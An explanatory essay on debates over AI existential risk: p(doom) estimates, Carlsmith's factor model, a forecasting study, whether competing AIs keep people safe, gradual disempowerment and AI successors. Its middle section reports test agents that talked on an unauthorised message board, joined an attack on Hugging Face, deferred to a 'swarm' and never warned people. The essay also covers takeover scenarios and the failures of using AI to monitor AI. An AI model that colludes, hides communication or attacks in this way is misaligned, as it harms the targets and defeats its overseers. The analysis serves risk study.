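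Craig Kaplan, who has designed AI systems since the 1980s, told the podcaster Liron Shapira in *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%* that his probability of doom, or p(doom), was 10 per cent. He thinks it would fall below 1 per cent if millions of people had a personal superintelligence, and below 0.01 per cent if networks of AIs checked one another's work. Prakash Narayanan, a commentator who once had "e/acc" in his Twitter profile, told Shapira that his p(doom) was 0 per cent, or perhaps 5 per cent at the high end. But he also sees a 5 per cent chance that silicon will have replaced every human body by 2050, which many risk advocates would call doom unless everybody had chosen it.

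| Person | Figure | When | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Almost 100% | Listed in 2025 | Extinction, if anyone builds superintelligence |
| Christiano | About 50% | November 2026 | AI takeover, if developers build AI as fast as they can |
| Amodei | 25% | September 2025 | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Hinton | 10–20% | December 2024 | Extinction within 30 years |
| Musk | 10–20% | March 2024 | AI ending humanity |
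| LeCun | Below 1% | December 2023 | Existential catastrophe |
| Noah Smith | 0.1% | By late 2026 | "Doom", in a debate with Shapira |
| Verdon | "Zero or near zero" | Quoted in 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AGI |

Amodei gave his figure at an Axios conference, Musk at the Abundance Summit in California and Hinton on BBC radio. Hinton said in 2024 that his own reading of the arguments put the risk above 50 per cent, but that he quotes 10 to 20 per cent to take account of people who think it is lower. Smith's 0.1 per cent is hard to reconcile with the substantial chance he now sees of AI killing most people with designed viruses. He may have changed his mind, or he may be counting only a catastrophe that leaves no survivors.

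Jensen Huang said in September that Hinton's 10 per cent figure was "not grounded on science", according to Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026). Christiano would partly agree, since he says in the lectures reprinted in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that there is no quantitative model and no set of comparable past events that could supply a number. An estimate of zero therefore has no better basis than Hinton's.

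### Carlsmith's six factors

Splitting the number into factors at least shows where two people disagree. The best-known attempt came from Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the foundation Open Philanthropy. He considered AI systems that make plans, understand how power would help them, and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy. He then estimated six probabilities for the period up to 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier claims were true:

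0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The table names the factors and adds two imaginary people who differ from Carlsmith only about alignment.

| Claim | Carlsmith | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to release | 40% | 90% | 9% |
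| Some released systems seek power in ways nobody intended and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **16%** | **0.16%** |

The pessimist and the optimist agree about how soon powerful AI will come and how much people will want it, but their estimates of doom differ a hundredfold because they disagree tenfold on each of two other factors. If the pessimist also puts the fifth factor at 90 per cent and the optimist puts it at 10 per cent, their estimates become 36 and 0.04 per cent. Someone could accept the first five claims and still have a very low p(doom) because they don't think an AI takeover would be bad.

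Carlsmith was unsure of his estimate. When he tried low and high values for the factors, the resulting probability ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

Critics say that splitting the estimate into many steps biases it downward, a mistake Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to put any step at 99 per cent, so every step they add lowers the product. Six steps at 90 per cent give 53 per cent, and twelve give only 28. People also struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have come true. If AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, the early warnings would have failed, and the next step should look more likely than it does today. Catastrophe could also happen without one of the steps, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point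 or two for that.

He tried to guard against the bias by reducing the argument to three factors, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again gave a total of about 5 per cent. The matching result is a weak check, because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent between versions. Using fewer factors can also mislead, since one broad factor can hide how many things have to happen for it to be true.

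### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes an attempt to find out what would bring the sides together. In April and May 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing by text and video. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, so most of them were not accelerationists. The worried group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by other effective altruists.

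| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI beats people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

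After this work, the concerned group's median estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics'. Many participants said that even the small changes they made to their estimates did not come from the arguments. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the gap, since each group could summarise the other's case well and the median sceptic had put in 80 hours.

The researchers also asked for questions that events would settle by 2030, and calculated how much each answer should change the two groups' estimates. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer would close an expected 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair, about 5 per cent of the gap. Questions about AI's economic effects would also do little to narrow the gap.

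A low score was partly to be expected, because the groups would hardly have disagreed so widely if one foreseeable event could settle the matter. They were also waiting for different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of an AI actually seeking power. The attack on Hugging Face comes close to what the sceptics were waiting for, so they might answer differently today.

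One reader of the study argued that a complicated argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record. This deserves some weight, but superforecasters earned that record mostly on political questions that resolve within about a year, and the institute's later panels have underestimated AI's progress. Another reader noticed that the concerned group began its summary of its own view by saying that survival requires many things to go right, and that the sceptics left this out when they summarised that view. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of the steps that lead to doom, but on this view the probabilities to multiply are those of the steps needed for survival. If survival needs five things, each with an 80 per cent chance, the chance of doom is 67 per cent.

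### Would more reading help?

Most AI researchers fall between these groups. AI Impacts, a project led by Katja Grace, surveyed thousands of them in late 2023. Some were asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5 per cent. Others were asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10 per cent. An outcome can't be less likely than any one way of reaching it, so the wording alone seems to have doubled the figure.

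In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts what they knew and what they believed. Only 21 per cent knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. Experts who knew less about such ideas were also less worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15 per cent thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

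Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. His data support this only weakly. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with denying that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about alignment. Field gave each participant a short passage, ranging from a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell to an ordinary news story, and found no clear change in their opinions. The superforecasters spent far more time with the arguments and still gave a probability of 0.12 per cent.

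The sample was small, only about a tenth of the people he emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship. Still, one result suggests that the camps are closer than their estimates imply. About 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent thought people overstate those risks. Some respondents must have held both views, which is consistent if they take a 2 per cent chance of disaster seriously but think 50 per cent is absurd.

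### Alignment, timing or the pace of change?

Both groups in the paired study were about 90 per cent sure that people would invent powerful AI by 2100, so disagreement about timing explains little of the gap. They differed over what would happen next. The sceptics thought humans would remain the main force in the world for centuries afterwards, partly because AI would lack physical skills and partly because some tasks would still need people.

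In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander separates when AI will be able to do knowledge jobs from when it will actually do them. He gives even odds that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of these jobs by 2034. He also gives even odds that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of that point, and a one in four chance that it will be doing so within three. A sceptic could accept his date for the invention and still expect adoption to take generations.

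Expectations of slow change can't fully explain the difference, though. If the sceptics had spread their 30 per cent evenly over a thousand years, about 2.3 per cent would fall before 2100, roughly 20 times the 0.12 per cent they gave for an existential catastrophe. Some of this gap exists because the thousand-year question also covered outcomes short of catastrophe, such as widespread misery. The rest comes from other beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth factors concern similar questions.

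The two groups reached these answers from different starting points. The sceptics observed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group began with the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Neither starting point is foolish, but both are weak evidence about superintelligence, because the usual pace of change comes from centuries in which nobody built one, and animals such as mammoths did not train the humans who displaced them, as people train AI.

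The accelerationists have different reasons for their low estimates, which depend much more on what they expect powerful AI to do, and what they would count as a catastrophe, than on AI remaining weak. Verdon expects AI to master matter at the quantum scale. Narayanan expects it to start improving itself within a year, although he thinks the need to pay for and build data centres will slow it down.

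### Who moved in November 2026

Several forecasters became more worried within days of METR's report on Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, Eli Lifland moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher about three years earlier and wrote that he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" complained that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence.

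In Toronto on 9 November, Christiano told his audience that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and "meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals run the world as humans do now, and even the American president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require it. He said the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he hopes the real figure is much lower because he expects them to take more care. At his second lecture, he put the period of "material risk" at six to 18 months, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

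Christiano went further in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He said the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. Three years earlier, in Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he had put the chance of very powerful AI arriving by 2030 at only 15 per cent. He now says his most obvious mistake was expecting everything to move much more slowly than it did. He changed his view because of METR's report and AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science.

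Mowshowitz thinks some people have changed their views too much, partly because they ignored earlier evidence and are catching up all at once. He also expects critics to declare the worriers discredited if 2027 passes quietly. He says the worriers should lose some credibility in that case, but only as much as the forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016, would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won.

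Suppose someone is undecided between Christiano's 10 per cent chance of a takeover in the next year and a sceptic's 0.1 per cent. If the year passes without one, their confidence in Christiano's figure should fall only from 50 to 47 per cent. His forecast of superintelligence is easier to test. If developers don't slow down and it hasn't arrived by November 2027, someone who was undecided between his one in three and practically zero should lower their confidence in his figure from 50 to 40 per cent.

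## Would many competing AIs keep people safe?

Prakash Narayanan expects AI to improve itself soon but puts the chance of doom at or near zero, because he thinks no single AI will get far enough ahead of the others to take control. Many accelerationists share this hope. On this view, if many AIs of similar strength exist, each one has rivals that can detect and resist it, and customers pay for the ones that behave usefully. The main danger they see is that one government, company or AI ends up controlling all the rest.

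### The case for many AIs

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and bayeslord argue that competition finds and uses resources better than central control does. Planners see only part of what is happening, and reports become less accurate as they move up a hierarchy. Planners also rely on models simple enough for a person to understand, so even total surveillance would not let them plan well. If the people at the top become corrupt, everything below them suffers. Verdon and bayeslord would prefer many small states with different rules, competing for members and capital until a few workable systems emerge.

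These are good reasons to expect a competitive civilisation to adapt well, but it could do so while many of its members fare badly. Markets improve partly by letting weak firms go bankrupt. Competition will keep people safe only if the winners also have some reason to look after them.

Narayanan, who spent almost 20 years in investment banking and private equity, thinks money provides that reason. In his debate with Shapira, he called AI a "multiplayer game". Somebody has to pay for every data centre, so an AI can grow only while it offers investors or customers something they want. He compares the usual doom scenario to a perpetual motion machine, because self-improving software would still have to wait for new data centres. (He wants AI to arrive faster but no longer calls himself an accelerationist, because he found the movement's interest in replacing humanity "icky".)

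The need for money and buildings is a good reason to expect delay. But it gives people control only while they hold the money. An AI that ran profitable companies could pay for its own data centres, and other AIs could invest in it. Narayanan also points out that billions of people don't believe in doom by 2050, but most of them have probably never considered the question.

Beren (2026), an AI researcher who blogs under his first name, makes a stronger case in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*. He calls a future with one dominant AI "monotheism" and a future with many "polytheism". He argues that a single dominant AI must be aligned at the first attempt, while with many AIs, people can learn from a badly aligned one and build a better one. He thinks the alignment researchers of 2015 would almost certainly have failed if they had needed to align GPT-4 without ever seeing it, but a few years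 of trial and error produced methods that work reasonably well. He adds that a few rogue AIs need not be fatal, just as most societies contain criminals and remain fairly safe.

### Rivals can cooperate

Risk advocates reply that the AIs might cooperate with one another and leave people out. Competition between two powers protects a third party only if the powers need something from that party. In 1884 and 1885, European governments that distrusted one another met in Berlin and agreed on rules for dividing up Africa, and no African ruler took part.

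In *AI 2027*, the leading American AI strikes a bargain of this kind with its Chinese rival, and they split the world between them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, told Rodriguez that if there were only a handful of superintelligences, they would control everything, including the robot armies and the information people see. Robin Hanson has argued that AIs would have reason to respect human property, since they would rely on the same laws to protect their property from one another. That would help, but governments have often seized a minority's property while continuing to protect everyone else's.

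The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 provides some evidence about how readily AIs cooperate. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents it was testing apart, but about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*. About 700 took part in the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and describe what they found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some agents wrote of "sacrificing" their own results for the "swarm". One of them wrote, "We should obey collective", and after some delay agreed to an experiment that would make it fail individually.

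The agents were also poor at checking one another. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an anonymous explainer, says that at least 20 considered whether to join the attack or other cheating, and that it has quotes from three that considered warning a person. METR found no evidence that any of them tried. About 500 agents stayed out of the attack, but staying out without telling anyone does little to check the others.

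Yet the incident only partly tests the accelerationist argument. All the agents ran on OpenAI's models, and many were copies of the same model. Copies share their training, so they are likely to find the same reasons persuasive, and agreement among 700 of them may be closer to one decision repeated 700 times. None of the agents worked for a rival company that would have profited from exposing the others.

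Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 per cent chance of raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that none does is 0.99^1200, or about six in a million. If they all decide alike, that chance is 99 per cent. The number of AIs therefore matters less than how different they are. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would prefer more variety. In *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (2026), he criticises the industry's vision of enormous data centres "that are copies of the same thing". Even rival companies' models learn from much of the same text by similar methods, so they may share some blind spots.

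People already depend on AI to check AI. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, because they did not have time to read all the records themselves. They did not notice it lying, but Mother Jones quotes them admitting that they might have missed a lie. Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time, but expects that to change with future models. Using a rival company's model as well would have given the investigators an independent check.

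### When attack is cheaper than defence

Even AIs that check one another can't prevent a disaster if attacking is much easier than defending. According to Beren, other AIs can contain a rogue one if enough of them are aligned and defence is at least as strong as attack. He thinks defenders generally have the advantage in computer security, though he suspects a fully self-improved superintelligence would be very good at breaking in.

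He finds biological weapons harder to judge. An attacker needs to release one dangerous virus, while the defenders may have to develop a vaccine and deliver it to billions of people. But the attacker, unlike the defenders, probably has to work in secret.

Adding more AIs adds potential attackers as well as guards. If 10,000 AIs each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of starting an unstoppable pandemic, the total risk would be about 1 per cent a year. With 100,000 such AIs, it would be nearly 10 per cent. To keep the risk at 1 per cent, the extra guards would have to make each attack about ten times less likely to succeed.

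In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, Shapira (2026) claims that "even with aligned ASI [artificial superintelligence], the equilibrium is lethal". In a later debate, he and Craig Kaplan, who wants networks of AIs to check one another's work, argued over whether peaceful "stoner" AIs could survive next to a "Caesar" that wants to conquer the universe. Kaplan said that an entity becomes more thoughtful as it gets smarter, but the orthogonality thesis gives us reason to doubt this. A better answer is that the peaceful AIs would not want Caesar to conquer them either, so they would have good reason to unite against it. Whether they could stop it would depend on how far ahead it was when they noticed.

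### How competition could push people aside

People could also lose control without any AI attacking them or even breaking a rule. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well largely because they can't function without them, and that this reason disappears once AI does the work.

About 60 per cent of American output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output, so companies need people as workers and as customers. But if AI makes better and faster decisions about investment and suppliers, a company that insists on human approval will lose business to one that doesn't. Minimum wages, payroll taxes and safety rules also apply to human workers but not to AI. When people expect AI to take over a job, fewer train for it, which makes human workers even easier to replace.

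People might still get richer for a while. Suppose their total income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold. They can buy more of most goods, but their share of the economy falls to a fiftieth of what it was, so AI-run businesses can outbid them for land and energy. At the extreme, people might struggle to afford necessities in a very rich economy.

Culture has depended on people too, since ideas and customs spread only if somebody passes them on. A custom that destroyed the community practising it usually disappeared with that community, which limited the harm it could do. If AIs write and recommend most of what people read, an idea could spread because AIs reproduce it easily, whatever its effect on people. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's chatbot adopted in 2023. Users published their conversations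 with it, and these entered the training data of later models. Even other companies' models can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used AI for policing could ignore its citizens with even less risk. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them.

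Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If the government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people depend on the state instead of the market, but the state no longer depends on them. Companies can also use their profits to influence politics and public opinion. Aligning each AI with its owner would not be enough, because every owner would still have reason to replace people before a competitor did. The paying customers may increasingly be businesses run by AI, which weakens Narayanan's reassurance that somebody has to pay.

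*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Voters who lost their jobs would keep their votes, and could use them to interrupt that progress. Influence also doesn't depend entirely on being useful. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians in rich countries court them, and Norway remained democratic after it found oil. These examples are only partly reassuring, because pensioners and Norwegians still live under governments staffed by people. Kulveit and colleagues also expect rivalry between countries to discourage any one of them from holding back, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence.

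### One controller, or better defences?

Accelerationists answer that any authority strong enough to control AI worldwide would be more dangerous than competition. Central control has failed catastrophically before. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials exaggerated harvests to please their superiors, the state took grain based on those figures, and tens of millions of people starved. Verdon and bayeslord describe this kind of failure, in which false reports go up the hierarchy and nobody can overrule the leader. AI could make such a government harder to remove, because the government would need fewer people to obey it.

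But governments could limit AI without planning a whole economy. A treaty on the largest training runs would restrict only a few companies. Enforcing it would still require inspectors with real power, and Verdon's worry about who supervises them is fair.

Buterin takes a position between the camps. He wrote his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* as a response to Andreessen's manifesto, according to Fortune (2023). He agrees that delaying technology has very high costs, but thinks AI is different enough to need unusual care. Unchained quotes his complaint that both sides have "far too many plans to save the world" by giving a small group extreme power. His followers on Twitter seem to share his dislike of monopoly. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 351*, reports that in nine out of nine polls Buterin ran, most people would rather delay highly advanced AI by a decade than let one group monopolise it.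 (Buterin's followers are hardly a random sample.)

He calls his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. It aims to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help anyone attack, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air, early detection of new diseases and more secure software. An air filter removes viruses regardless of who made them and gives its owner no power over anyone else. These tools address the danger that attack is easier than defence, but they would not stop AIs from making deals with one another or companies from replacing their staff with AI.

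Buterin doesn't rely on a balance among AIs to solve those problems. He worried in the same essay that the balance would be unstable, because Ethereum has had to work hard to stop any one program or group from dominating its network. By January 2025 he was more cautious. Bitcoinist quotes him saying that it is "not clear that the default outcome is automatically positive", with superintelligence possible within five years. He called for rules on legal liability and, if those proved too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Verdon, who favours going as fast as possible, debated him on a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*.

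### How far ahead could the leader get?

The camps disagree mainly about whether self-improvement will give the leader an advantage too large for rivals to match. According to Beren, one AI can win outright only if the time it needs to double its capability is much shorter than its lead over its closest rival. If training each new model takes three to six months, a leader that is three months ahead is at most one generation ahead.

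The growth model of AI research shows how such a lead could change. Suppose the leader's first doubling takes six months, and a rival follows the same path three months behind. The table shows how many times more efficient the leader's software is than the rival's.

| Return to research (r) | After the leader's first doubling | After ten doublings | After twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.4 times | 1.07 times | 1.01 times |
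| 1 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.25 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 35 times |

If r is below 1, the rival almost catches up, even though it stays three months behind. If r is above 1, the three-month lead becomes a huge advantage in under four years, unless a shortage of chips or something else slows the leader first. The rival could narrow the gap by copying or stealing the leader's methods, and the leader could widen it by sabotaging the rival. Beren thinks the quickest way to do that would be a cyberattack on the rival's computers. Winning elections or buying up all the chips would probably take too long in a close race.

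Beren weakly expects that no single winner will emerge, because AI research still needs chips, electricity and long training runs. He is unsure, partly because future AIs might learn new skills without retraining, as people do, and so improve much faster. Kokotajlo expects whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligence to gain unprecedented economic and military advantages. If he is right, unrestricted competition could produce the single controller that accelerationists fear most. If rivals can keep up, a takeover by one AI becomes less likely, but every company and government would still face competitive pressure to replace people.

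## Would the future have value if AI replaced us?

Some accelerationists would not mourn if AI systems replaced humans as the main agents shaping the future. They regard these AI successors as rightful heirs. To agree with them, a person has to believe that AI can have experiences that matter, that it would use its power for something worth achieving, and that it is acceptable for people to lose their place if both are true. These beliefs are easy to confuse, but the first does not imply the second, because a conscious AI could devote a galaxy to something pointless. The first two also do not imply the third, because a kind and happy AI could have gained control of the Earth by killing eight billion people who wanted to live.

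### The heirs

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave AI successors their best-known name, "mind children", in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He expected intelligent machines to work for people at first and then, like grown children, to seek their own fortunes while we, their aged parents, "silently fade away". He thought little would have to be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us and would benefit from doing so.

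Moravec also hoped that some people would join the machines. He imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a conscious patient's brain with a computer simulation, one thin layer at a time, until the patient's mind runs entirely on the machine. He thought a person was a pattern rather than a particular piece of matter, so the patient would survive. On that view, some of humanity's machine heirs would be former humans.

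Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argues that power will inevitably pass to AI or to "augmented humans". He gave Dwarkesh Patel four reasons: no government or consensus speaks for all of humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

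Patel accepted all four steps, but they prove less than they seem to. Countries without a common government have agreed on narrow bans, such as the one on blinding laser weapons, and a treaty on superintelligence would also be narrow. If augmented humans count as successors, succession could also mean that people change a great deal without being replaced.

Sutton has a separate reason for welcoming the change. He divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust, stars, life and designed things. People can have intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works, but designers who understood it could change it deliberately. He thinks people should be proud of starting the fourth stage, and that they can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring or as strangers. In his February talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) recommended "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

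Verdon and bayeslord draw a similar conclusion from evolution in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue that humans would never have appeared if every species among our ancestors had been afraid of new branches. They expect people to eventually see loyalty to the human form as we now see the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. Verdon calls himself a post-humanist and thinks intelligence must move to non-biological hardware to reach the stars. But our ancestors didn't choose their descendants, and many new branches wiped out their neighbours. This history explains how humans came to exist, but it doesn't show that the species that were wiped out should have welcomed their replacement.

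Dan Faggella, who runs an AI market-research company and a podcast called The Trajectory, is more selective about what should replace humanity. He defines a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. In *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, he describes his interviews as a search for intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity".

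He usually sets two conditions. The successor must be conscious, with a rich inner life, and it must have what he calls autopoiesis, the ability to keep remaking itself and to discover new abilities and new kinds of value. He thinks a race between companies or countries is likely to produce something that meets neither condition, so he favours international coordination to prevent such a race. He therefore wants the same outcome as many accelerationists but, like the risk advocates, dislikes rushing towards it.

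### Could a machine have experiences?

The best-known argument that machines could be conscious resembles Moravec's surgery. In "Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia" (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers imagined replacing a person's neurons one by one with chips that do exactly the same job. The person would behave as before and still say that red looks vivid. If experience disappeared along the way, either a single chip ended it, or it faded gradually while the person was badly wrong about what they were experiencing. Chalmers found both implausible and concluded that the material probably doesn't matter to consciousness as long as the organisation stays the same.

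The argument applies to machines that copy the organisation of a brain in detail. Language models don't, so someone can accept the argument and still doubt that GPT-6 Astra feels anything. Some scientists also reject the conclusion. According to neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical causal structure. An ordinary computer would then have almost no consciousness, even while running a perfect simulation of a human brain.

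In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues took 14 indicators of consciousness from leading scientific theories and checked AI systems against them. They judged no system of that time a strong candidate for consciousness but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. Their method assumes that the right computation is enough for consciousness, which contradicts integrated information theory.

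### Would unconscious AI lose?

Verdon thinks no one will have to test for consciousness. The *Notes* claim that unconscious "zombie" intelligences are at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage, so competition will remove them.

The same document calls consciousness a phase transition that intelligence goes through once it is large enough. If that were true of every kind of intelligence, there would be no advanced zombies (highly intelligent AIs without consciousness) for competition to eliminate. If such AIs are possible, Verdon needs evidence that conscious AIs would outcompete them.

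Evolution provides a little evidence about whether AI would be conscious. Brains use a lot of energy, so if consciousness adds to that use, it probably does something useful in animals. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual part of the brain, can point to objects they say they can't see, but they rarely reach for a glass of water on their blind side unless somebody prompts them. Conscious sight seems to help people act on their own initiative. But consciousness may only be the way brains do this, and an AI might do it without being conscious, just as aircraft fly faster than birds without feathers.

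An experiment would need pairs of AI agents with the same computing power, data and training. One agent in each pair would have a feature that some theory identifies with consciousness. In global workspace theory, that feature is a small shared store whose contents go out to every other part of the system at once. The two agents in each pair would compete at long tasks with unexpected setbacks. Since Verdon's claim is about thermodynamics, the researchers should compare results per unit of energy.

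If the agents with a workspace kept winning, that would show that a workspace is useful. It would support Verdon only if the theory is right that a workspace makes an agent conscious, and the contest can't test that. Researchers would need independent evidence for the theory, most likely from people, who can report what they experience. If integrated information theory is right, Verdon's prospects are worse, because a conscious machine and an unconscious simulation of it could behave identically, so neither would have a behavioural advantage.

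Even a small advantage in how fast they multiply would eventually determine whether most AIs are conscious. Suppose conscious AIs start out outnumbered a thousand to one but multiply 1 per cent faster in each generation. They catch up after about 700 generations, because 1.01^694 is roughly 1,000. If they instead multiply 1 per cent more slowly, they fall another thousandfold behind in about the same time.

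Bostrom took the second possibility seriously long before e/acc existed. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), he described a world in which uploaded minds hand more and more of their functions to specialised software because it does the work better, until nothing conscious remains. *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the possible result as a society of technological marvels "with nobody there to benefit", which he calls a Disneyland without children. Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) depicts an economy of this kind, which moves too fast for anyone who still thinks as a conscious self to keep up.

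Bostrom doesn't claim that this will happen, and he has no better test for consciousness than Verdon has. But Verdon's reassurance holds only if Bostrom's scenario won't happen, and nobody has shown that it won't. Even if competition favours conscious minds, those minds could suffer. Pain is useful to animals because it makes them avoid injury, so competition could favour minds that suffer whenever they fall behind.

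### Land and the will to think

According to Science and Culture, Vincent Lê writes that Nick Land is committed to an absolute, "if inhuman", knowledge of the real, and that people can help only by getting out of the way. Land is not trying to preserve anyone's inner life.

Land defended the idea in a 2013 blog post, "Against Orthogonality", whose target is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently. His argument runs roughly as follows:

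1. Even supporters of the thesis admit that nearly every goal is easier to reach with more resources, more efficiency and, above all, more intelligence.
2. Nature has never produced a final goal except by letting one of these means grow until it became an end. Animals needed energy and ended up enjoying food.
3. An intelligence that uses itself to improve itself will outcompete one that works for anything else.
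4. Intelligence therefore tends to become its own end, and a superintelligence devoted to paperclips is a fantasy.

In a later post, "Will-to-Think", Land considers a case in which Gandhi is offered a pill that will make him far more intelligent but may change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. Land thinks refusing would be self-contradictory, because Gandhi would be trusting something other than intelligence to tell him what is right.

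Risk advocates reply that a means can be useful for every goal without becoming a goal itself. Almost everyone who wants to do something expensive needs money. A few people become misers, but most spend the money when the time comes, and someone can save hard for a house without loving money. An AI whose goal was to make paperclips could likewise make itself more intelligent only as long as that led to more paperclips.

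Gandhi can also refuse the pill without contradicting himself. He can think it would make him better at finding out facts and still expect that he might not mind killing people afterward. If he cares about those people now, he has a good reason to refuse. Land has to assume that greater intelligence also improves a person's aims, which the orthogonality thesis denies.

His second step is stronger than his critics usually admit. Evolution did turn means into ends, and training might do the same. A model that always gains from collecting information could come to value information for its own sake. But that value would come from how people trained the model, and different training could give it a different end.

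The third step depends on how long the contest lasts. Suppose two AIs start at the same size, and one reinvests all its gains and grows at 10 per cent a year, while the other spends a tenth of its gains on art and grows at 9 per cent. After a century the first is 2.5 times as large as the second, and after a thousand years it is about 9,000 times as large. But an AI that values art could reinvest everything for a thousand years and make its art afterwards, so the goal doesn't slow its growth until it starts spending. Land's conclusion holds only if the contest never ends and a rival is always ready to take whatever the art-loving AI has not defended.

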